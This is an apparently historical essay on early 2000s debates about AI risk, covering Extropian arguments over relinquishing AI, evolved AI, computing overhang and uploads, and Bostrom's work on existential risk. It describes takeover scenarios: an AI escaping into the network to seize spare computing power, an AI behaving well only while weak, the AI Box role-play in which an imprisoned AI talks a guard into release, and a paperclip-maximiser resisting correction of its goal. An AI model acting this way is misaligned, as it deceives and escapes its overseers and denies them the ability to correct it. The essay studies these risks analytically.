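The Extropians had begun to react in March, before most of them had read the essay. One member predicted that many would disagree with Joy's belief that the end of humanity could and should be prevented. The same member distinguished the end of humanity from the end of "humanity as we know it", which many transhumanists wanted because they hoped to become something else. Another member, whom More quoted in his reply, called the essay "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and found it sad that it came from the heart of Silicon Valley. Ken Clements, who had read it, expected it to be a watershed.

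Max More gave a fuller answer on 7 May in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that relinquishment could not work. Six billion people would have to agree to give up technologies that promised both cures and weapons, and governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which were terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He thought a partial ban would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He therefore wanted open societies to speed up their research and work on defences at the same time.

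The nuclear example supports More's argument less clearly than he suggested. Fifty-five years after the first nuclear weapon was built, fewer than ten states had them, and a delay that long would be very valuable to anyone who needed time to make AI safe. But Joy himself had explained why nuclear weapons were easier to control, and an AI project needs no uranium plant that an inspector could find.

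More's second objection was moral. People were dying every day of disease and old age, and the technologies Joy wanted to stop might save them. More called these deaths the "serial extinction of humanity". He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and hell is infinitely bad. He thought Joy had likewise reached his conclusion by assuming that relinquishment would require little sacrifice and would probably work, whereas More thought it would require enormous sacrifice and had practically no chance of working.

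He also said that relinquishment might be wrong even if it did improve the odds of survival, because survival alone was not enough for him and he also valued knowledge and progress. This is a weak reason to accept a high risk of extinction, since extinction would end human knowledge and progress too.

Max More agreed that runaway AI was a real danger. He suspected that it had received less attention than nanotechnology because AI seemed to get further away as researchers made progress. He proposed that people absorb each advance in computing into their organisations and their own bodies, so that they would never have to compete with a separate population of machines. That might work if machines improved slowly enough for people to keep up, but it gives no protection against a hard takeoff, in which machines would improve too quickly for people to absorb the advances.

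More (2000), in *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*, told the press on 18 May that Kurzweil and a growing number of transhumanist thinkers had joined in the rebuttal. Tihamer Toth-Fejel (2000), in *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, was calmer. He expected people to muddle through "with only a few major catastrophes", which assumes they could recover from each one. Yudkowsky was much closer to Joy about the danger. In early 2001 he wrote that the threats Joy described were all more or less real and only the remedies were unworkable.

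### Breeding an AI or waiting for uploads

Eugen Leitl also thought that permanent relinquishment would fail, but he wanted to delay one kind of AI. He told the list in April 2001 that AI was too complex for people to write by hand, and pointed to the many teams that had tried for decades. He thought the practical method was to evolve it. An evolutionary algorithm generates many variants of a program, scores each on a task, keeps the best and repeats the cycle with variants of them. The programmer has to define success but doesn't have to understand the program that achieves it. This makes the method powerful, but it also means nobody has designed the program's motives or can easily read them.

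J. R. Molloy drew the opposite conclusion in September 2000. He proposed breeding AIs in huge numbers and terminating any that seemed unfriendly, until docility became hereditary. Leitl asked how anyone would supervise a billion AIs and guarantee their behaviour in every possible situation. He also asked whether Molloy had ever been bitten by a dog. He argued that an advanced AI was useful because nobody could predict what it would do, since otherwise a simple program could do the same work. In another post that day he concluded that any AI useful enough to be worth having would be dangerous, and that people would build it anyway because human intellects are scarce and expensive.

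Later that month, Molloy was still arguing that people could cull unfriendly prototypes during development. Culling would remove AIs that misbehaved during the tests, but not one that behaved well only while it was weak. Molloy therefore needed a reason to think that an AI that was friendly in the laboratory would stay friendly once it had more power.

Leitl argued that a superintelligence would have no reason to cooperate with people. Cooperation can evolve among selfish agents if they meet repeatedly, recognise one another and gain from dealing together, but a superintelligence would gain nothing from dealing with people, just as a householder gains nothing from a distant ant colony. He added in October that it might have a use for the atoms in their bodies. His argument is a good objection to relying on trade or habit, but it doesn't apply to an AI that values people for their own sake,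 which Yudkowsky hoped to design.

Leitl (2000) agreed with Yudkowsky's decision to avoid evolutionary methods but doubted that a designed AI could escape evolution. Yudkowsky asked why a superintelligence would split into competing varieties when that would serve neither friendliness nor its own survival. Leitl replied that it didn't need a motive, because anything that copies itself imperfectly with limited resources is subject to natural selection, and an AI that spread far enough through space would have to copy itself. Yudkowsky could have answered that computers can check copies for errors and that an AI would want its copies to keep its goals. That would deal with accidental errors, but an AI that kept redesigning itself would also have to foresee the effects of every deliberate change.

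Leitl proposed his alternative on 28 September 2000. He wrote that the only thing that might work was not to build AIs by evolutionary algorithms until there were mature uploads. Others would hold back AI until as many people as possible had moved into computers. Uploaded people could think at machine speed and improve themselves as AIs do. In time, he thought, they would become indistinguishable from the AIs, which would remove the threat.

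Leitl (1999), in *The race between Nanotechnology and AI*, considered uploading harder to achieve than AI. He explained that it required either preserving a brain and destroying it while scanning it, or sending between a million and a billion tiny machines into a living one. He judged this hard for humans but trivial for an AI, so he expected AI to come first if nobody intervened. He planned to speed up uploading and restrain AI. When a newcomer asked in April 2001 how to help bring about a singularity, he put neuroscience and nanotechnology at the top of the list.

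Yudkowsky had already criticized the timing of such a plan. In July 1999 a member called den Otter proposed uploading everyone in a project at the same time. Yudkowsky guessed in reply that nanotechnology would become possible in 2015, AI beyond the human level in 2020 and uploading in 2040, but that ordinary people would not be able to upload until 2060. On those dates, the plan required 45 years without a nanotechnology war. Yudkowsky (2000) reopened the argument the following March in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, telling den Otter that a seed AI before 2015 was realistic but that uploading a thousand people by then was not. He was right about uploading, but no one had built a seed AI by 2015.

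Leitl also admitted that the first people to upload might grow impatient and refuse to wait for the rest, who would then be "dead meat". Others might not want to upload at all, and he wondered whether to respect their wishes or to upload them anyway and give them a day or two to decide whether to end their new lives. A much later discussion, *Superintelligence 27*, notes that if uploads come first, there may still be a second transition to AI. The second transition should be less explosive, because uploads would already be fast and numerous, but people would have to survive two dangerous changes.

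### Yudkowsky's numbers

The dispute reached its peak in a thread called "Keeping AI at bay". Leitl asked whether the people who wanted to build AI habitually let their children play Russian roulette, or football on a minefield. He thought any non-negligible probability of disaster made the attempt a terrible idea. He said Joy was right on this point and asked people to "just hold the horses until we're ready".

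Yudkowsky answered on 30 April 2001. He agreed that the danger was real but said that nobody could eliminate such risks, so the question was how to minimise them. He argued that people who find any risk of extinction intolerable will increase it, because they will choose a tiny chance of perfect safety over accepting a moderate risk. In his example, relinquishment has a 1 per cent chance of working, which leaves no risk, and a 99 per cent chance of failing, which leaves a 60 per cent risk because secretive groups build the technology instead. Going ahead openly carries a 20 per cent risk.

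The total risk of trying to stop is 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 0.60, or 59.4 per cent, almost three times the 20 per cent risk of going ahead. Yudkowsky thought Joy could prefer trying to stop only if he treated a 60 per cent risk and a 20 per cent risk as the same total disaster.

On the same figures, if p is the chance that an attempt to stop succeeds, the risk of trying is (1 − p) × 60 per cent. This is lower than the 20 per cent risk of going ahead only if p is greater than two thirds. In general, stopping is the better choice if p is greater than 1 − g/f, where g is the risk of going ahead and f is the risk after a failed attempt to stop.

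| Risk of going ahead | Risk if the attempt to stop fails | Stopping wins if it succeeds more than |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 2 times in 3 |
| 50% | 60% | 1 time in 6 |
| 20% | 30% | 1 time in 3 |
| 20% | 20% | never (any chance of success is enough) |

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If going ahead carries a 50 per cent risk, the attempt to stop needs to succeed only one time in six. Fifty per cent was the top of the range Joy had given at Stanford, although his figure covered every technology that worried him. He may have understood the difference between 20 per cent and 60 per cent but thought going ahead more dangerous than Yudkowsky did. If a failed attempt does no harm, as in the last row, there is no reason not to try. Yudkowsky's case therefore depends on the claims that stopping would almost certainly fail and that a failed attempt would make things worse.

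He offered the figures as an illustration and did not say how he would estimate any of them. He thought a failed attempt at relinquishment would make things worse because it would drive the work into secrecy among "rogue factions". This is More's argument about disarming the responsible, with figures added. Cautious people would plausibly obey a ban more readily than reckless ones, but nobody on the list showed that this would triple the risk.

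The example also fits Joy's proposal better than Leitl's. Permanent relinquishment either holds or breaks down, so two outcomes describe it fairly well. Leitl wanted a delay, which could partly succeed and would leave some risk even if it fully succeeded. If, to use equally invented figures, a successful delay left a 10 per cent risk and a failed one left 30 per cent, a delay that worked more than half the time would be better than a 20 per cent risk. Yudkowsky could still say that careful groups would slow down first. He had explained in detail why slowing down increased the risk, and he told Leitl to explain in equal detail why it reduced it.

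Yudkowsky wanted Friendly AI before nanotechnology, because he thought a Friendly AI would help people survive nanotechnology more than nanotechnology would help them make a Friendly AI. Before 2000 he had said that his main reason for hurrying was to beat the nanotechnologists, and that he could not even try to slow them down without handing the technology to dictators. Leitl wanted uploads before AI. Neither man was for or against technology in general. Bostrom soon turned the question of which technology should come first into a general principle.

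### Underused hardware

Leitl gave his reasons for delay on 1 May, after the science-fiction writer Damien Broderick asked him what being "ready" would mean. Leitl answered that it meant being less vulnerable, and described how the disaster might happen. Hardware was improving much faster than software, he said, so a growing share of hardware capacity was going to waste in a worldwide network full of badly written programs. Sooner or later somebody would find an evolutionary method that used the hardware far better, breed an AI with it, and let the AI into the network on purpose or by accident. The AI would take over the wasted capacity, and people might soon be dead "as a simple side effect".

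Researchers later called the unused capacity a "computing overhang". According to *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), if the software for general intelligence arrives late, there could be enough cheap computing power for AIs to outnumber people quickly and to think thousands or millions of times faster. Leitl also thought that the spare power would help to find the software.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist, immediately questioned the suddenness. He accepted that software lagged behind hardware but saw no reason why it should catch up in one leap. If hardware stopped improving for a while, companies would have a strong incentive to use what they had more efficiently, and the gap would shrink gradually. Leitl agreed that this was possible. If unconventional methods produced good results early, everybody would rush to adopt them and there would be no explosion. But he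 didn't expect it, because programmers were attached to their tools and faster machines kept hiding how inefficient their software was.

He named two mechanisms that could make the change sudden. The first was a system that evolved its own way of evolving. In an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, the programmer fixes how programs mutate, and most mutations are useless. If the rule for making mutations could evolve too, the system would get better at finding improvements and so would improve faster and faster. The second was a program that learned to break into machines across the network and steal their computing power. He hoped for an early and stupid version of such a program because, although it would do great damage, it would force people to repair the network's weaknesses before anything more intelligent could exploit them.

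Sandberg had tried to evolve mutation rules and found it very hard. He said that a good rule depends on the problem, and that for vague and complex problems there may not be one. He had also seen no evidence that large amounts of computing power produce intelligent behaviour without the right algorithms. Leitl conceded that one could run random programs on computers the size of a solar system and get nothing if the starting conditions were wrong, and that it might take several decades of hard work to get past the first barrier. With these concessions, the scenario was still possible but no longer a reason to expect disaster soon.

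Damien Sullivan doubted that an evolved AI would improve itself at all, because it would be a "cryptic mess of intelligent code", almost as hard for the AI to understand as the brain is for us. Leitl answered that there would be a large population of such AIs, all altering their own code and the hardware it ran on. Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to avoid Sullivan's problem, since its programmers would give it a design it could understand.

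Leitl and Yudkowsky nevertheless agreed that faster hardware makes it easier to build an AI carelessly. With enough computing power, a builder who would otherwise have to understand intelligence well can let the machine search for something that works. If computing speed doubles every two years, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, it increases 1,024-fold in twenty years. A search that needs a thousand computers at the start of that period would need only one at the end, so a ban that once had to cover a few large laboratories would have to cover anyone with a computer.

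Yudkowsky inferred that a careful group should finish before careless ones could begin. In the contents list of *Creating Friendly AI*, which appeared that June, he marked regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and selective support with a plus sign. Leitl inferred that people should keep evolved AI off the network until they could match it. The premise is a bigger problem for Leitl's proposal, because he estimated that an early upload would be many orders of magnitude less efficient than an AI evolved for the same hardware. Computers would therefore have been powerful enough for AI many years before anyone could run uploads, and somebody would have had to enforce the delay all that time.

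The premise doesn't show that Yudkowsky's group could finish in time or that its design would work. Sandberg's objection also weakens both positions, because if intelligence depends mainly on algorithms nobody has found, faster computers don't create a clear deadline for either man's plan.

### The quarrel of June 2002

A year later the two men were still arguing, with less patience. Leitl now held that any seed AI that took off was "defaulted for Blight", a reference to the malevolent superintelligence in a novel by Vinge. He meant that the AI would end life on Earth through its side effects and then spread into space. He reasoned that its makers could not constrain it because it would develop in ways no human could foresee.

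Yudkowsky replied on 9 June that he had never claimed to constrain the AI's growth. He meant the AI to want good things of its own will, so that it would help catch its makers' mistakes. He also denied that disaster was the default "at current levels of computing power", because anyone able to build a seed AI on the computers of 2002 would have to be very competent. This argument again relied on the hardware premise. But as Yudkowsky's own account of Friendly AI had made clear, someone can be good at making a mind intelligent without being good at choosing its goals. Neither man could cite an example, because nobody had built a seed AI.

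Leitl said that Yudkowsky could choose for himself whether to build the AI, and that how to enforce a ban on such research was a separate question for later. Yudkowsky called enforcement "the crux of the entire issue". He argued that an attempt to slow research would slow non-profit and university groups before companies, companies before armies, and liberal democracies before rogue states. That order is plausible for a voluntary appeal, which only the willing would follow, but less obvious for a law with inspections, which might be easiest to apply to large companies. Yudkowsky also had a stake in the question, since he worked for a non-profit that wanted to build the AI itself.

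Yudkowsky repeatedly asked Leitl for a concrete alternative. According to Yudkowsky, Leitl had once described one in an online chat. A small group of uploads would agree not to make themselves more intelligent. Before anyone built an AI, they would scan and store a few million people, distribute them around the solar system, and only then lift that restriction. Leitl had later said this was only a sample scenario, and he now said he had no specific one. Yudkowsky asked how there could be enough computing power to upload millions of people without someone using spare power in a basement to make an AI.

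Leitl's remaining proposal was to intervene in the early stages. He pictured a few sites where an explosive process might start, and thought people could influence how many there were and how strong the feedback was at each. Yudkowsky objected that Leitl had not said what anyone could do to change either one. The criticism was fair, though one can imagine such measures, such as limits on who may run large experiments. For a seed AI about to take off, Leitl's instructions were to use an emergency shutdown or high explosive, then report it to the "Turing police", who track down illegal AIs in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*.

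They also disagreed about the burden of proof. Leitl said the person who wanted to change all the rules had to show that the change was safe. Yudkowsky refused to play "burden-of-proof tennis" and said he could only choose between plans detailed enough to examine. That standard favored whoever had written the most, and the lack of a good plan for delay did not make his own plan safe. Leitl never explained who would stop the other projects if Yudkowsky gave up his.

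By then Leitl had objections beyond the risk that the AI might kill everyone. He told Yudkowsky that he did not trust anybody "who goes on two legs" with such a decision, and that he would consider an AI with absolute power to enforce its rules evil even if the rules were good.

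## 2001 to 2003: Bostrom defines existential risk and argues for acting early

While Leitl and Yudkowsky argued on the lists, Nick Bostrom was writing an academic paper on the same subject. He presented an early version in April 2001 in Palo Alto, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. He thanked Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute and Robin Hanson, among others, for comments, and wrote that discussions with Bill Joy had also helped. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defined a term already in use on the Extropians list and argued that reducing such risks should dominate the plans of anyone who wants to help humanity as a whole.

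### A scale for disasters

Bostrom measured a risk by its scope, its intensity and its probability. Scope is the size of the group in danger, and intensity is how badly each member would suffer. Leaving probability aside, he sorted risks into six boxes:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Your car is stolen | Death |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

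Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential." Such a risk is both global and terminal. A terminal disaster kills its victims or permanently prevents them from living the sort of life they wanted, unlike an endurable one, which people can recover from or find ways to live with. A life sentence, for example, is terminal for the prisoner.

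Bostrom took "potential" to include a "posthuman" civilisation, whose members would be far more capable and live far longer than people do now. A human race that lived in comfort forever with the technology of 2002 would therefore have suffered an existential disaster. He accepted this consequence, and wrote that without technology our chances of avoiding existential risks would be nil. Joy's relinquishment, if permanent and broad enough, would itself be the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent. A reader who doesn't want a posthuman future has no reason to accept this part of the definition, but can still agree that extinction would be a catastrophe.

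The definition also refers to intelligent life from Earth rather than to human beings. Moravec had left it unclear whether "our culture" survives if machines carry it on without us. Under Bostrom's wording, machines that replaced humanity and made full use of its potential would not be an existential disaster.

He divided existential disasters into four classes, with names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper instead of a bang:

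- In a **bang**, intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act.
- In a **crunch**, people survive but can never become posthuman, for example because civilisation collapses after using up the easily mined coal and metal that it would need to rebuild.
- In a **shriek**, a posthuman world comes about but is only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. One upload might improve itself faster than anyone else and arrange the world to suit its own preferences.
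- In a **whimper**, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value.

Bostrom's main example of a whimper resembles Leitl's claim that no AI could escape natural selection. Uploads and AIs can copy themselves almost instantly, so they could evolve very quickly. Those that spent some of their resources on play or other unproductive "hobbies" would lose ground to those that spent everything on competing. Bostrom thought only a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest level of organisation, might be able to prevent this. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

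### Where superintelligence belongs

Bostrom listed eleven kinds of bang, roughly in order of how likely he thought they were to cause extinction. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. An engineered virus came fifth. He offered the ranking as a starting point for discussion, not as a firm assertion.

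Bostrom's example was Yudkowsky's subgoal stomp. He described a machine that turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem, and cited a draft of Yudkowsky's book for further analysis. This outcome is a bang because everyone dies suddenly. The fit isn't perfect, though, because a machine that went on calculating might itself count as intelligent life from Earth.

Bostrom listed flawed superintelligence again among the shrieks. A machine with faulty goals might take over without ending intelligent life, but leave a world with little of what people would have wanted. A small group might also control the first superintelligence and give it goals that served only the group's own values. The same programming mistake could therefore lead to more than one class of disaster, depending on how the machine's goals affected the future.

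Bostrom was more doubtful about crunches. A superintelligence might hold humanity back indefinitely, but one able to do this would probably count as a form of posthumanity, which would make the result a shriek. He thought a conventional war between people and robots of roughly human ability, the scenario familiar from films, was extremely unlikely.

### Why ordinary precautions fail

People usually learn to manage a danger by suffering from it. After a shipwreck or an epidemic, the survivors change their habits, and the next one does less harm. Bostrom pointed out that nobody can learn this way from a disaster that leaves no survivors, or leaves them permanently unable to recover. He wanted foresight instead of trial and error, which meant taking and paying for decisive preventive action before anyone had seen the harm.

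For the same reason, he thought, existing institutions and moral habits might be no guide. People formed them in response to wars, plagues, earthquakes and dangerous animals. Even the worst of these, he wrote, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of the species. Our sense of fear developed in the same conditions, so it was probably badly matched to the size of the new threats.

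Bostrom allowed that some existential risks come in milder versions. Small asteroids, for example, hit the Earth more often than large ones and help astronomers estimate the danger. But he thought most of the serious risks had no such precedent. Whether AI has one depends on whether failures grow gradually with the power of the machines. Goertzel expected that they would, which would have let people learn from the small ones, while Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff.

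Safety from extinction is also hard to fund because it is what economists call a global public good, which everybody enjoys whether or not they paid for it. A country with a twentieth of the world's people that counts only the benefit to its own citizens will pay for a safety measure only if the total benefit is more than twenty times the cost, although the measure would be worthwhile for the world if the benefit exceeded the cost at all. Most of the people who might benefit have not been born and cannot pay. Markets and separate governments will therefore tend to buy too little safety. This argument does not depend on any forecast about AI and is the hardest of the four to dispute.

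Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks. Because of this neglect, he thought a million dollars could make a vast difference to research on existential risks, whereas the same money spent on world peace would achieve very little. This is a separate reason for acting early, and it holds only if researchers could already do something useful, which later critics denied.

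### The estimate of 25 per cent

Bostrom gave one figure for the overall probability of existential disaster. "My subjective opinion is that setting this probability lower than 25% would be misguided," he wrote, adding that the best estimate might be considerably higher. The figure covers all four classes of disaster, including the failure to develop technology, so it is not an estimate of the risk from AI. He set no date by which the disaster would happen.

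Bostrom described two ways to estimate the overall probability of existential disaster. The direct way is to give each disaster a probability and add up the probabilities. He ranked the disasters but did not publish a probability for any.

The indirect way starts from general features of the world. Bostrom thought the lack of any sign of alien civilisations told him little. It might mean that civilisations usually destroy themselves, but it could just as well mean that some step already behind us, such as life getting started, hardly ever happens. He also noted that our survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because only survivors are around to consider the question.

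Bostrom's own simulation argument was the indirect argument he called pessimistic. He argued that a civilisation with enough computing power could simulate huge numbers of people like us, and that if many civilisations did so, most minds like ours would be simulated. Anyone confident of not living in a simulation must therefore believe either that civilisations like ours almost never become posthuman or that posthumans almost never run such simulations. Only the first possibility makes our prospects look worse, and he had no way of measuring how likely each one was.

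Bostrom said he had no room to explain in detail how the evidence combined, so readers cannot check his figure of 25 per cent. It is the judgement of someone who had thought about the subject for years. He added that even a probability of about 1 per cent would justify very serious attention to the subject because so much was at stake, which is essentially Good's argument of 1970.

### Choosing the order of technologies

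Bostrom agreed with More and Yudkowsky that someone would almost certainly break a complete ban on a profitable technology. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single violation could be fatal with machines that copy themselves. He thought people had more influence over how fast technologies arrive and in what order than over whether they arrive at all. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons, and defences against hostile nanomachines before the machines themselves.

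This principle could have supported either side in the quarrel on the lists, but Bostrom mostly sided with Yudkowsky. He argued that a superintelligence could advise on policy and help to build defences against nanotechnology quickly, whereas having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was Leitl's case. If it was important to reach superintelligence through uploads, nanotechnology would help by making uploading much easier.

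The principle is harder to apply to technologies that both create and reduce danger. Bostrom listed information technology among those to pursue "as vigorously as possible", because it could make people collectively wiser and help them enforce regulations. But Leitl and Yudkowsky had agreed that faster computers make it easier to build an AI carelessly. A more consistent use of the principle would have favoured research on an AI's goals over research that only makes machines more powerful.

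He also wanted governments to keep force available as a last resort. He imagined that a laboratory had just built a general-purpose nanotechnology factory, that others would soon follow, and that weapons were much easier to make with it than defences. Most countries might accept temporary limits and inspection. If one still refused after all attempts at persuasion, he argued, the others would have to compel it, by a pre-emptive strike if necessary, because going ahead without safeguards would itself be an act of aggression. This was an answer, for nanotechnology, to the problem of enforcement, which Yudkowsky would soon call the crux of his dispute with Leitl. It was harder to apply to the AI Leitl described, which might develop on anyone's computer and so leave no clear target for a strike.

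Bostrom proposed a general rule of thumb for decisions called "Maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He contrasted it with "maximin", the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is best. Some risk of extinction always remains, so the worst possible result of every action is extinction. Maximin would then recommend whatever is most enjoyable in the time left, which Bostrom joked meant that we should all start partying.

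### Paperclips and the first goal

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom focused on superintelligence alone. He suggested that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, and that the first superintelligence might have no rival. It could then kill other agents, persuade them, or block their efforts. Like Vinge, he doubted that confinement would help. As preliminary evidence, he cited Yudkowsky's "AI Box Experiment", a role-playing game in which one person plays an imprisoned AI and tries to talk another into releasing it.

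Bostrom warned, as Yudkowsky had, against expecting a superintelligence to have human motives. It might be content to serve people without wishing to rebel, or it might have the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible and resist any attempt to change that goal. If well-meaning programmers made a big enough mistake, such a machine could turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, without hating anybody. Because paperclips are harmless and nobody wants an unlimited number of them, the reader can't explain the disaster by malice.

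People usually credit this paper with the paperclip example, but some credit Yudkowsky, who was using it at about the same time. The underlying idea was certainly in Yudkowsky's 2001 book, which Bostrom cited. The example shows what could follow from such a goal, but not how likely programmers are to produce one.

Bostrom advised giving the machine a philanthropic top goal. He thought at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of the benefits. If the total was vast, how it was divided might matter little, because even a tiny share could provide a very long and very good life. He thought it more important that the builders not make the machine serve only themselves or whoever had paid for it. The machine could help work out what people meant by a request, but only if it already had the goal of helping them.

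Bostrom argued that a friendly goal would last because a machine judges any change to its goal by the goal it already has. Yudkowsky's car-painting AI had resisted correction for the same reason. Bostrom took this as a reason to build superintelligence with one explicit top goal, but he pointed out that the paperclip goal would last too. Yudkowsky had proposed dealing with this problem by making the AI uncertain about its goals. In his short paper, Bostrom recommends the stable goal without explaining how anyone would correct a mistake in it.

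Bostrom concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He reasoned that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will eventually build it, so humanity will have to face that risk at some point. If it arrives before nanotechnology and goes well, it can remove the danger from nanotechnology, whereas the reverse order would require people to survive both risks.

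This argument assumes that delaying superintelligence would not make it much safer. Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction and superintelligence a 20 per cent risk. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 20 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, so the total risk is 28 per cent. But if researchers use the extra years to halve the risk from superintelligence, the chance of surviving both rises to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, and waiting becomes slightly safer, with a total risk of 19 per cent. The safer order depends on how much the extra time would reduce the risk, so developing superintelligence "with great care" and developing it "as soon as possible" can conflict.

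### Ten million years for one percentage point

In *Astronomical Waste*, published the same year, Bostrom (2003) compared speed with safety directly. He began with a seemingly overwhelming case for speed. Stars are burning in empty space, and an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support people. He estimated that our supercluster of galaxies contains 10¹³ stars, that a computer built around each could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating one human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. Together, the computers could run 10³⁸ minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. His more cautious estimate counts only biological people, ten billion to a star, and still gives a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second.

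Bostrom argued that utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, even though their view might seem to favour faster technology above all else. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people can realistically change the date of space colonisation only by years or decades, so a delay would lose a tiny fraction of the future while extinction would lose all of it. He wrote that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

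He did not show the calculation. If the usable future lasts a billion years and humanity has a 99 per cent chance of reaching it, the expected future is 0.99 × 1 billion, or 990 million years. Removing the last percentage point of risk adds 10 million years, which a delay of 10 million years would exactly cancel. When the chance of success starts lower, the same percentage point justifies a longer delay. Raising the chance from 74 to 75 per cent justifies a delay of up to about 13 million years, since 0.75 × 986.7 million equals 0.74 × 1 billion. If the future lasts 10 billion years, these delays are ten times as long.

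The number of people per star multiplies the gain and the loss equally, so it cancels out of this calculation. Rejecting the 10³⁸ figure as absurd therefore does not change the figure of 10 million years, which depends only on how long the future lasts and on counting all its years equally.

The assumption that all years count equally is easier to challenge. If each year counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, a percentage point of safety is worth a delay of only about ten years. Bostrom noted that utilitarians usually reject such discounting for moral purposes, and he thought that the loss from delay would still be enormous with some discounting. That may be true, but discounting would shorten the delay worth accepting for more safety to a timescale on which people actually make decisions.

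Danger during the delay has a similar effect. If some other catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of destroying humanity each year, ten years of waiting cancels the percentage point of safety gained. Yudkowsky, who feared a nanotechnology war, made this kind of argument. Bostrom's figure compares safety only with the starlight wasted by waiting, so it does not imply that waiting is safe.

### If only people now alive count

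The figure also depends on the assumption that creating additional happy people is good. Many philosophers think instead that our duties are to people who exist, or who will exist whatever we do. Bostrom called this a "person-affecting" view and worked out what it implies.

If nobody now alive lives to see space colonised, extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each of six billion people. Bostrom put this loss in the same range as those from world poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, preventing extinction is very important but doesn't automatically come before everything else.

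The result changes if some people alive today might survive long enough to benefit. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs, such as a cure for ageing, below 1 per cent. Even a small chance might be worth a lot, because survivors could gain billions of years of experience with greatly expanded abilities. But a person who dies of old age before the breakthroughs misses out as surely as one who dies in a catastrophe, so somebody with this view has to balance safety against speed.

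Bostrom did not say how long a delay a given reduction in risk would justify in this case, but figures from his two papers allow a rough estimate. One percentage point of extinction risk for six billion people is 60 million expected deaths. In 2002 he had put the world's death rate at 150,000 a day, and at that rate 60 million people die in 400 days. If everyone who survives gains equally, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 400 days.

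| Whose lives count, and how | Delay worth one percentage point of safety |
|---|---|
| Everyone over a billion years, equally | 10 million years or more |
| Everyone, with each year counting 0.1% less than the last | About 10 years |
| Only people now alive | About 400 days |

Readers tended to remember the first row. Peter (2007), in *Astronomical Waste*, a post on his Bayesian Investor blog, praised the paper for showing that philanthropy should mainly prevent extinction on most reasonable views that "aren't completely selfish or very parochial". That is too broad, since someone who cares about all six billion living people is neither selfish nor parochial, and Bostrom had treated that view separately. According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, later writers usually use the phrase to mean the loss if humanity never expands into space, whereas Bostrom meant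 the loss from expanding late.

### Three objections

Bostrom argued that people have to act on their best current estimate of a risk, whatever it rests on, though critics can fairly complain that the probabilities are invented. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and those in charge had to decide whether to proceed even if nobody could give a probability. Ignition later turned out to be impossible, but Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk because those in charge could not be sure of that at the time.

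This is a good reply to someone who wants to treat an unknown risk as zero, but it is less useful for deciding what to do. That requires estimating how much a particular action changes the risk, which is harder than estimating the risk itself. In 2001 nobody could say whether founding an institute to build a Friendly AI made extinction more or less likely. Ignorance also doesn't justify giving every striking possibility at least a 1 per cent chance, as Bostrom did with the breakthroughs in his lifetime, because more than a hundred mutually exclusive possibilities cannot all have a 1 per cent chance.

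Another objection is that when the stakes are huge, even tiny probabilities can determine what we should do. More had already compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager. Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10²³ people at a time, over ten million centuries, gives 10³⁰ future lives. An action that cut the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would then save ten billion expected lives. That is more than the number of people alive in 2003, so by this reasoning the action would be better than saving all of them for certain, although nobody could ever tell whether it had any effect. Bostrom accepted the principle, writing that "even the slightest effect" on the chance of colonisation outweighs any effect on its date.

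His defenders can answer that he did not think the risk was tiny. A 25 per cent risk, or even a 1 per cent risk, is larger than many that people insure against. One per cent of six billion people is 60 million, which is enough to justify a serious effort without counting future people who might live around other stars. The answer works, but it only supports putting existential risk among the world's most important problems, whereas Bostrom had told utilitarians to make it their priority "number one, two, three and four".

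Bostrom's definition of existential risk excludes a conventional world war or a Nazi-style state lasting a decade, which he classed as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. Under Maxipok, futures with and without such a war are both "okay" if neither ends in existential disaster, so the rule gives no reason to prefer peace for its own sake.

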